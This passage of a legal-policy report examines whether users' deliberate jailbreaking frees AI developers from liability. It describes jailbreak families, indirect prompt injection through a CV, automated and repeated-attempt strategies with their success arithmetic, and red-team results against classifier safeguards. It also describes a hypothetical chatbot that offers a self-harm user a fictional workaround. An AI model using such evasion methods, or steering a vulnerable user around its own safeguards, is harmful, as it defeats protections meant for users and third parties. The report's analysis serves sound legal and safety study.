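# Jailbreaking AI safeguards: does deliberate circumvention by users free the developer from liability?

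## The developer's argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build AI chatbots use safeguards, also called guardrails, to try to prevent certain kinds of output, including malicious software, instructions for weapons, sexual images of children and long passages of other people's books. An adversarial prompt is an input written to defeat a safeguard, and a jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that succeeds. If someone is then harmed and sues, the company can make the circumvention argument, which is that it took due care and the person who defeated the safeguard is responsible. American courts have only begun to hear this argument. They decide most injury cases under tort law (the rules on compensation for wrongful harm), which differs from state to state.

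### The layers around a chatbot

Protection starts in training. After its first training on internet text, a language model will continue almost any text, prohibited or not. The developer, the company that trains the model and builds its safeguards, therefore has people rate the model's answers and uses the ratings in further training, which shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rated well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a second method, adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks on their own model and train it to handle them properly. Developers need a specific example of each weakness before they can train against it, so attackers who find a new one have an advantage until the developer catches up.

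Refusing is also harder than it sounds, because a teacher and a terrorist can ask the same question, such as where a country's defences against biological attack are weak. On some subjects, a flat refusal is a poor answer. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that its Claude models would respond to conversations about self-harm with some nuance instead of just ending them.

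The next layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user does not normally see. It sets out what the chatbot is for and what it must avoid. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that when instructions conflict, the company wants its models to put OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business that has built a product on the model, then the user's. Many of the rules are defaults, such as tone, which a user may change. A smaller set is fixed, and most of these prohibit conduct that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, or break the law. The model learns to rank instructions through training, which does not guarantee that it will always do so correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not fully follow the Spec, partly because no training process can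 cover every situation.

Filters are programs separate from the model, usually called classifiers, that inspect what the user sends and what the model is about to return. Anthropic runs several at once, each tuned to a particular kind of violation. When one flags a conversation, the system can immediately add instructions to the system prompt or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. Filters also use computing power, and one strict enough to catch more attacks will usually block more harmless requests too.

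Account monitoring covers longer periods. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and searches the summaries for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign. It can then warn the account holder or, in severe cases, close the account. It also tries to block fraudulent new accounts. Much of this happens after the model has answered, but it leaves the developer with a record of who tried what and how often, which either side may want to use in court.

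The terms of use come last. The developer can use them to tell the user what it forbids, to justify closing an account, and later to argue that the user broke a contract, but they do not block any output by themselves.

Developers combine these measures because each one misses some prohibited requests, an approach known as defence in depth. If three layers each miss one prohibited request in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one request in a thousand gets past all three. Yet a user who sends 700 differently worded requests still has about an even chance of getting one through. The misses are also probably related, since wording that disguises a request's purpose may get it past more than one layer. The approach also depends on the developer running the model itself. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy without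 the developer's filters or monitoring.

### Parties and claimants

A deployer often stands between the developer and the user. Deployers are businesses that offer products built on a model, frequently one made by another company. A bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, may run on a model that the bank could not have trained and cannot inspect. One company can also be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. OpenAI's own documents, however, use "developers" for the businesses that build on its models, which this report calls deployers. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, an analysis of AI agents that hire people to carry out tasks, Krook (2026) calls the developer a "third person in the room" whenever a user instructs an agent, because the developer has already set the limits within which the agent works.

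The injured person may be the user, in which case the user or the family sues. Megan Garcia brought such a claim against the chatbot companion company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) recounts that Garcia blamed the chatbot's human-like design and a lack of safeguards, and that a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed. This type of claim is harder to make if the user defeated safeguards, because the developer can point to the injured person's own conduct.

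Unlike the user, a claimant whom the user harmed wrote no prompts and agreed to no terms. A woman suing over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

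Rights holders make a different complaint, that a model has reproduced their text. The alleged wrong is the output itself, whether or not anyone was injured. The American Law Institute is a private body whose summaries of the law carry weight with American judges. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draft principles for the courts, covers bodily injury and property damage and leaves copyright to separate work. When the institute announced the project in 2024, the project's reporter, Mark Geistfeld, said there was not yet enough case law on AI to restate.

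### What a claimant must prove

Most claims for physical injury can rest on negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things the claimant ordinarily has to prove: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the claimant suffered an injury the law recognises, and the breach caused that injury.

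Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm, including people with whom it has no contract. Breach is a failure to take that care. In judging it, courts consider how foreseeable the danger was, how grave the harm could be and how burdensome adequate safeguards would have been. A developer will defend itself by pointing to its due diligence, meaning the testing, safeguards, monitoring and repairs it can show it carried out. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue, than for injuries to people or damage to property.

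To prove causation, the claimant must first show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. A missing filter may have made no difference if the user could have found the same material in a library or written the same program unaided. The claimant must also show proximate cause, meaning that the link between breach and injury was direct enough for the law to hold the defendant liable. Someone else's later act, called a superseding cause, can break that link. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that the modern trend is to let a third party's misuse cut off liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They add that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

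Under strict liability, someone injured by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller by proving the sale, the defect, the injury and the causal link, however careful the seller was. Good testing therefore does not by itself defeat a fully strict claim. Few product claims are fully strict, however. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe American product liability as a mixture of strict rules and rules close to negligence, in proportions that vary by state. Courts have also not settled whether an AI model is a "product" at all. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence should be the main body of law for developers, partly because it takes better account of the benefits a general-purpose model brings to people other than its maker.

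The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient. In a civil case the claimant normally has to show that each element is more likely true than not. Breach is hard to prove because the company that built the model holds much of the evidence about its safeguards. Where a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, Ramakrishnan would let the claimant reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The burden moves to the defendant when it raises an affirmative defence. Such a defence accepts the allegations for the sake of argument and gives another reason why the defendant is not liable, according to *Defense*, an entry in FindLaw's online law dictionary.

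A complete defence bars any recovery, while a partial defence only reduces the damages. For a long time, even slight carelessness by the claimant could be a complete defence. California's supreme court abandoned that "all-or-nothing" rule in 1975 in favour of comparative fault, which divides responsibility by share of the blame. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), the standard jury instruction, requires the defendant to prove that the claimant was negligent and that this negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The jury then decides the claimant's percentage of the blame, and the judge reduces the award by that percentage. A claimant with $100,000 in losses and 30 per cent of the blame receives $70,000.

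### The circumvention argument in five premises

Developers have made versions of the argument both as defendants and as claimants. OpenAI told a court that 16-year-old Adam Raine, whose family is suing over his suicide, had intentionally worked around ChatGPT's safety filters, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports; and xAI has sued a user of its Grok chatbot, Terry Harwood, alleging in a complaint quoted in The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that Grok refused his requests and he kept altering them. Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

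1. The user deliberately defeated the safeguards.
2. The developer had taken reasonable care.
3. The defeat was not something the developer had to guard against.
4. The user's act, not the product, is the legal cause of the harm or the source of the output.
5. The law therefore excludes the developer's liability instead of dividing it.

In a negligence case, much of the developer's argument denies things the claimant has to prove. A developer that says it took reasonable care is contesting breach, and one that blames the user's act is contesting causation. If the developer instead asks the jury to assign part of the fault to the user, it generally has to prove that part itself. The third premise is about foreseeable misuse, which means use that goes against the maker's instructions but that the maker should have expected. Foreseeability bears on both breach and causation, so one finding about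 what the developer should have expected can weaken the argument on both. The "therefore" in the last premise depends on an unstated step, because blaming a user does not by itself clear a developer. Krook, writing about criminal law, would create offences for users who knowingly bypass guardrails and would also hold developers strictly liable for public harm.

An invented case shows how each premise can fail separately. Alder trains a model and builds its safeguards. Birch sells a technical-support assistant that runs on the model. Cole, a technician dismissed by a cold-storage warehouse, asks the assistant for a program to shut down the warehouse's refrigeration, and the assistant refuses. Over two evenings, Cole sends forty reworded requests that conceal the purpose, until the assistant produces the program. Cole runs it, the cold rooms warm up overnight, and $400,000 worth of food spoils.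 Cole has no money, so the warehouse owner sues Alder, and Alder makes the circumvention argument.

Changing either of two facts would weaken Alder's argument. If the records showed that Cole asked once, in plain words, and received the program immediately, Cole's intentions would be just as bad, but there would have been no safeguard to defeat, so the first premise would be false. If Cole did make the forty requests, but Alder had never tested how its model handled requests to sabotage industrial equipment, Cole would still have broken through a safeguard, but Alder would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

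The third premise is doubtful if Alder's testing was as thorough as anyone's but the technique Cole used had been circulating publicly for months. A good general testing record would not settle whether Alder had to block that technique. For the fourth premise, suppose the technique was new and Cole wanted only to blank a display panel for an hour as a prank, but an error in the assistant's program stopped the compressors instead. Cole's misconduct is still relevant, but the food spoiled because the product malfunctioned, so Alder could less easily argue that the user's act alone was the legal cause.

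The last premise can fail even when a jury accepts most of what Alder says. The jury may find that Cole was much more to blame, but also that forty similar requests from one account in two evenings should have triggered a review. If it puts 80 per cent of the fault on Cole and 20 per cent on Alder, in a state where each party pays only for its own share, Alder owes the warehouse owner $80,000, whereas it would owe nothing with a complete defence.

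## What makes a prompt adversarial

The circumvention argument assumes that the user deliberately defeated the safeguards, but researchers do not agree on what that involves. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the lack of a standardized definition of a valid jailbreak makes it harder to track how vulnerable language models are. Existing definitions rely on what the user intended, what the model produced or how the user wrote the prompt, and each of these tests gives wrong answers when used alone.

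### Intent, effect and form

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks, as voluntary guidance with no legal force. It defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". By this definition, even a failed attempt is a jailbreak, though many people use the word only for attempts that succeed. The taxonomy places jailbreaks under "misuse enablement", where an attacker seeks to "deliberately circumvent" the owner's technical restrictions. The glossary entry for misuse enablement omits "deliberately", which could matter a good deal if a lawyer quoted the entry in court.

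Intent can mean a wish to do harm or a wish to get past a safeguard. The wish to do harm is a poor test of whether a prompt is adversarial. In the warehouse example, Cole could intend harm without having to defeat any safeguard, and a tester whom Alder pays to attack its model writes adversarial prompts without intending any harm. The wish to get past a safeguard is a better test, but a user can try to defeat a safeguard that isn't working. For example, a user who has read that a certain phrase unlocks a chatbot might add it to a request for a fraudulent email, when the phrase does nothing and the model would have written the email anyway.

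Other definitions emphasise the effect. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a jailbreak aims to find a prompt that causes a model to generate "harmful, toxic, or objectionable" text. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted surveillance, refers to responses that violate usage policies. Neither definition depends on the output alone, but a court might be tempted to judge a prompt that way because an output is easier to examine than a state of mind. If it did, it would treat a chemistry student's ordinary homework question as adversarial when the answer happened to include a prohibited passage, and it would miss any carefully disguised request that the model refused.

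*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites research that identified 131 online jailbreak communities and found recurring strategies, including unrestricted personas, storytelling, invented settings and claims to be exempt from the usual rules. Novelists and players of role-playing games do much of this innocently. Vassilev and colleagues also list translation into a less common language, but a Welsh speaker may write in Welsh for ordinary reasons. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared real conversations on a broad set of complexity measures and found that jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary chats. Complexity therefore can't identify an adversarial prompt, though a lie can reveal one even when the prompt is short.

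### A combined definition

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak by both the form of the prompt and its effect. The attacker takes a harmful request *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse, applies a transformation *T*, such as a rewording or a false context, and sends *T*(*P*) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the reply, *M*(*T*(*P*)), fulfils the malicious intent of *P*. Whoever judges the reply compares it with the original request, because the disguised version may no longer reveal what the attacker wanted.

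Unlike the simpler tests, this one requires that the model would normally have refused the plain request. That requirement excludes unlocking phrases that made no difference and anyone who merely asked. The test assumes that somebody had a harmful request in mind and disguised it on purpose, which is often disputed in lawsuits. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also limits jailbreaks to prompts aimed at safety guardrails and content policies, whereas adversarial prompting in general can have other aims.

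The best definition therefore combines purpose with effect. A prompt is adversarial if the user knows that the safeguards exist to prevent a certain output and designs the prompt to evade them. It is a jailbreak if the model then produces that output and would normally have refused a plain request for it. A series of prompts can also work together as a jailbreak. Disguise, false context and repeated rewording are evidence of the user's purpose, but the definition does not require any particular one of them, or a wish to do harm. "Deliberate circumvention" is a fair description of a jailbreak in this sense.

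### Official and contractual wording

The European Union's AI Act separates attacks from ordinary errors. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people. They must also be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, technical solutions must address inputs designed to cause a mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) draws the same distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unintended output.

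It is unclear whether a paying customer can be an unauthorised third party. Cole has permission to use the support assistant but not to make it write sabotage software, so the words support either reading. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, refers to "malicious third parties", which fits Cole's motives but does not settle his status. This matters less for the circumvention argument because the article requires resilience either way, though proof that the user acted deliberately may change which paragraph applies. The article covers only high-risk systems and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

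Companies' own bans are broader. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closest to the combined definition, since it prohibits "intentionally" bypassing guardrails without prior authorization and lists jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards", and its *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Neither clause mentions intention. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, which now provides Grok, bans "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" without defining any of them. Earlier versions of that policy carried the name xAI.

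Read literally, the OpenAI wording could apply to someone who bypassed a filter without knowing it was there. A developer that proves a breach of such a clause has therefore not yet proved that the circumvention was deliberate.

### Prompt injection, red-teaming and requests the model grants

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a chatbot receives its trusted instructions, such as the system prompt, together with text from less trusted sources. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish direct injection, which the user types, from indirect injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind.

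Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV. A recruiter asks an assistant to summarise the CV, and the assistant follows the hidden instruction and sends the other applicants' files to a stranger. The recruiter is the user, but is also a victim who only asked for a summary. The developer can still blame the applicant, but it cannot say that its user defeated the safeguards. This should be clear from the logs, where the hostile instruction appears in the CV and not in the recruiter's messages. The AI Act's phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits the applicant better than it fits Cole.

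Red-teaming can use the same prompts as an attack, but permission usually separates the two. Vassilev and colleagues describe red-teaming as a structured effort to find a system's flaws, often by adversarial methods. SpaceXSI exempts members of an official red team and anyone with its "official written consent". The earlier wording, in xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing", which would have been harder to prove. Since 2 August 2025, European law has required providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

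Sometimes a model simply complies with a prohibited request. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok created and published sexualized images of minors in response to user prompts, in apparent violation of its own policy. A user who openly asks for such an image breaks the rules and may well commit a crime, so the developer can still blame the user for asking, but the user did not circumvent any safeguard if the model complied at once.

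### Evidence of intent

Most evidence of the user's purpose will come from the conversation log. A refusal is particularly useful because it shows that the user had notice of the restriction from then on. The next few messages may show whether the user dropped the subject, explained the request or tried again with a different story.

Account records can add to the evidence that a prompt was adversarial. Anthropic prohibits users from creating several accounts to get round guardrails and from returning through another account after a ban. Someone who loses an account for requesting malicious software and opens another under a false name the same evening will struggle to claim ignorance of the rules. A false name alone proves less, since many people use one for privacy. Outside the company's records, investigators may find that the user copied a prompt word for word from a jailbreak forum.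 That suggests the user was looking for a way around the safeguards, although a curious teenager might paste in a popular prompt without knowing what it does.

Logs show what the user typed, but the user's reason has to be inferred. They also don't show whether a disguise made any difference. An expert could test this by sending the request without the disguise many times to the same version of the model, with the same system prompt and filters, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If the model refuses 98 times in 100, the disguise probably got the user past the safeguards. If it refuses only 40 times, the user might easily have received the output just by asking. Testing a newer version is much less informative, because the developer may have fixed the weakness in the meantime. A developer that intends to blame its users therefore has good reason to keep old versions of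 the model along with the logs.

### Hard cases

A novelist asks a model for a realistic scene in which a character breaks into a hospital's computer network. The stated purpose is true and a convincing scene rarely needs working code, so this is not normally deliberate circumvention. It becomes circumvention, even with a literary motive, if the model writes the scene but refuses to supply working code and the novelist keeps changing the plot to get it. Drafts of the book would help to show whether the story was genuine, and the log would show whether the requests had stopped being about the story. Some prohibitions apply whatever the purpose. Anthropic, for example, bans the sexualisation of minors even in fiction.

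Rewording a refused request twenty times can be innocent or not, depending on what the user changes. A network administrator who asks how to test the company's own firewall may innocently add more true detail after each refusal. Anthropic tells users that encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and it lets users in some fields, including cybersecurity, apply for adjusted safeguards, so it evidently expects its filters to block some legitimate work. A user who claims to be an administrator in the fifth message, a police officer in the ninth and a schoolteacher in the fourteenth can fairly be described as deliberately circumventing the safeguards. Assessing xAI's allegation that Terry Harwood kept altering requests after Grok refused them requires knowing what he changed, which a count of attempts does not show. The wording of the refusals also matters, because a user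 who is asked to explain the purpose of a request has a reason to try again.

"Deliberate circumvention" is least accurate as a description when the user is vulnerable and the model suggested the workaround. OpenAI has said that 16-year-old Adam Raine intentionally worked around ChatGPT's filters, so courts may have to decide what "intentionally" requires of someone in distress. In a hypothetical case, a distressed user asks about self-harm, and the model refuses but adds that it could discuss the subject for a story. The user replies that it is for a story. The developer can point out that the user saw a refusal and then said something untrue. But the model had offered the story as an acceptable condition, and someone in crisis may not understand that meeting it defeats a protection. Calling this deliberate circumvention would be misleading without further evidence, such as earlier conversations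 in which the user had used the same pretext unprompted. The log would record who first mentioned a story and whether the user had already disclosed the distress, in which case the model had information that contradicted the pretext.

Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation without any trick by the user. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that extended context can weaken safety constraints, but the evidence comes from attacks that researchers designed, and ordinary users may not have the same effect. A user who drifts between subjects and eventually receives prohibited output has not deliberately circumvented the safeguards. The *SoK* definition is hard to apply to this case, since there may have been no original request to disguise. However, some planned attacks also begin with harmless-looking messages and build up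 gradually, so a harmless opening does not prove that the user had no plan. An early refusal followed by a step-by-step return to the same subject would suggest a plan, as would several conversations that follow the same path. Sending the final request to the model in a fresh conversation can show whether the output depended on the earlier messages, but not whether the user intended them to have that effect.

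Users accused of jailbreaking have a strong counterargument if the feature they used was sold as permissive. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) warn that the service may respond with sexual situations or violence if users choose certain features or write suggestively. Someone who selects such a feature and receives what the terms describe has not circumvented a safeguard. Advertising, settings and on-screen warnings would help show how the feature was presented. The counterargument no longer holds if the feature has its own limits and the user disguises a request to get past them.

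Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a review by an American children's media organisation, reported that sexually suggestive or "nudifying" image requests averaged nearly 6,700 an hour by early January 2026. That rate, equivalent to about 160,000 a day, looks more like ordinary use than the work of a few skilled intruders, though it does not show how many users disguised their requests. The review also found that teenagers could easily get past the mobile app's age question by lying. A 15-year-old who does so has deliberately defeated an age check, and the signup record would prove it, but the lie does not show that the teenager defeated any of the limits that also apply to adults.

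A researcher who breaks a chatbot's safeguards while testing it in good faith has circumvented them deliberately, but it would be unfair to call the researcher malicious or to suggest that they wanted the harm the safeguards exist to prevent. Whether the testing breaks the company's rules depends on permission. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" as well as circumvention, so good intentions alone do not satisfy its policy. A test plan, limits on what the researcher kept and a quick report to the company would support a claim of good faith. If someone else later causes harm with the same technique, the date of that report may become evidence against the developer, because it shows when the company learned that its safeguard could fail.

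## How safeguards are defeated and how often

A user may need ten minutes or several weeks to deliberately get past a safeguard. The difference matters to the argument that circumvention frees the developer from liability, because a developer's claim that it took reasonable care depends partly on how hard its model was to break. Government and private testers now measure that difficulty, though mostly for requests about weapons and hacking.

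### Why safeguards fail

The usual explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes. The first, "competing objectives", arises because training rewards a chatbot for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, but also for refusing harmful requests. A user can write a prompt in which refusing would break a seemingly harmless instruction, and the model sometimes follows the instruction. The second, "mismatched generalization", arises because safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than the internet text a model learns from. The model may therefore understand and answer a request written in a form that its safety training never included.

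Wei and colleagues tested this account by using it to design attacks. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the harmful requests tested on the leading models of the time, including every request taken from the developers' own red-teaming. Those models are long out of date, and the attacks may have worked for reasons other than the ones this account gives. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood" and the two causes as a prominent hypothesis.

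The account does explain why larger models have not solved the problem. More computing power does not remove a conflict between training objectives, and a more capable model can handle more kinds of input, so its safety training has more to cover. Filters can also miss inputs that the main model can handle. The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gives the example of a conversation in a language that the main model can process but a weaker monitoring model cannot.

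Filters also fail when they check too little of the conversation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described two filters, one for the user's message and one for the model's answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation because some answers look harmless without the question. Their replacement checks the answer together with the question while the model is still writing.

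Some failures follow from a choice about how many harmless requests to block. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately blocks some probably innocent cybersecurity requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this "safety margin" larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

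### The main kinds of attack

Attacks that supply a false context, such as a fictional setting or a claim of authority, mostly exploit competing objectives. Attacks that disguise the request, for example by changing its language or format, mostly exploit gaps in safety training. An attacker can also escalate gradually over a long conversation.

In automated search, a program varies a prompt, checks the model's reply and tries again. This can be expensive because it may take many requests, but it tends to be the most effective method against models that resist the others. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A user without the skill to automate a search can simply repeat the same prompt, which may succeed after failing once because chatbots choose their words partly at random.

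People often combine these methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and calculated that they can be combined in more than 100 million ways. No developer can train a model against each combination, so safeguards have to work against attacks the developer has never tried.

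Getting past a safeguard can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered a set of difficult science questions with 74.2 per cent accuracy. When they used two attacks that disguise requests and answers, accuracy on the same questions fell to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. An attacker may therefore defeat the safeguards and still receive instructions that don't work, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that better disguises would reduce accuracy less.

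### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next. The chance that all of *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1 per cent, a user has about a 50 per cent chance of success after 69 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 99 per cent after 500. Cole, who sent forty requests to the support assistant in the warehouse example, would have had about one chance in three. A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 is therefore strong protection against someone who tries once, but weak protection against someone with time to make hundreds of attempts.

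Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one disguise in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but a user who picks one disguise at random and sends it five hundred times also has only a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, because the attempts all succeed or fail together. A user who tries different disguises is much more likely to succeed. One who learns from each refusal does better still, because the chance of success rises with later attempts. Developers lower that chance again by fixing weaknesses they notice.

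Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that attackers who get ten attempts at what it calls prompt injection succeed about 50 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 6.7 per cent chance of success. The same defence would therefore look strong or weak depending on which rate its developer published.

Account bans limit the number of attempts, *k*. If the developer closes an account after twenty failed attempts, a user with a 1 per cent chance each time has only an 18 per cent chance of succeeding before the ban. With five accounts, the same user gets a hundred attempts and a 63 per cent chance. How well a ban works therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account and whether the developer can tell that the same person is behind both.

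### How long experts need

Testers differ in what they count as a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock behaviour that is probably harmless, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, as opposed to making a model say something toxic once. Most of the published figures concern universal jailbreaks. What counts as a jailbreak can also be disputed in public. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

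By its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though the work required had grown. The institute asked expert testers to obtain prohibited answers about biological weapons from two leading models released six months apart. The testers needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique for the earlier model, but for the later one they needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new attack. This comparison covers only two models in one of the best-defended subjects, and the institute found much less progress elsewhere.

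In a later test of cybersecurity safeguards, the institute's experts took six hours to jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the safeguards before the update.

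The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) found that the success rates of prompt injection had also been falling as developers improved their training methods.

### Anthropic's classifier tests

Cunningham and colleagues provide some of the most detailed figures on a single kind of defence. Anthropic invited outside testers to find one strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as complete as those of a model without safeguards. The company tested four versions of its filters:

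| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Harmless and harmful traffic refused | Computing cost of the filters (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, costlier one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

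The final version saves money by reusing calculations that the main model has already made. A very simple program checks these during every conversation and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a more expensive filter. The whole system refuses about 0.05 per cent of requests. The filters in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs. Given this improvement, the company could no longer say that strong filtering had to be slow, expensive or annoying to customers.

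The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the first version's failure rate, their 198,000 attempts would have found three or four. If discoveries occurred at random, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none even with no improvement. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards during the research, which makes the rounds harder to compare.

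No tester found an attack on the final version that answered all eight questions in the required detail. Testers in the reward programme found none on the third version either, but according to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. When participants in a reward programme find no such attack, the result is therefore evidence of what they could do in the time they had, and a stronger team may do better.

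### System cards and what happened after release

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* summarises the card for Claude Fable 5. A public reward programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, which produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on particular tasks. A private programme received 2,000 submissions and found none. The security company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying and failing to create ransomware with an earlier model protected by Fable's safeguards. That is a short test, since the testers who fully broke the first of Anthropic's four filter systems needed 27 hours on average, though on a different set of questions.

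Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July. It argued that the jailbreak was minor, because every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code.

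The company then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless programming work more often. At 99 per cent, someone who made a hundred independent attempts would still have up to a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the filter. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, which, if correct, matters more than the percentage blocked.

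According to Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026), the later Claude Fable 5.1 also has safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The AI industry has no agreed way of rating how serious a jailbreak is, so a developer that calls one minor is applying its own standard. Anthropic has proposed a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily someone could find them.

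### The same attacks on competing models

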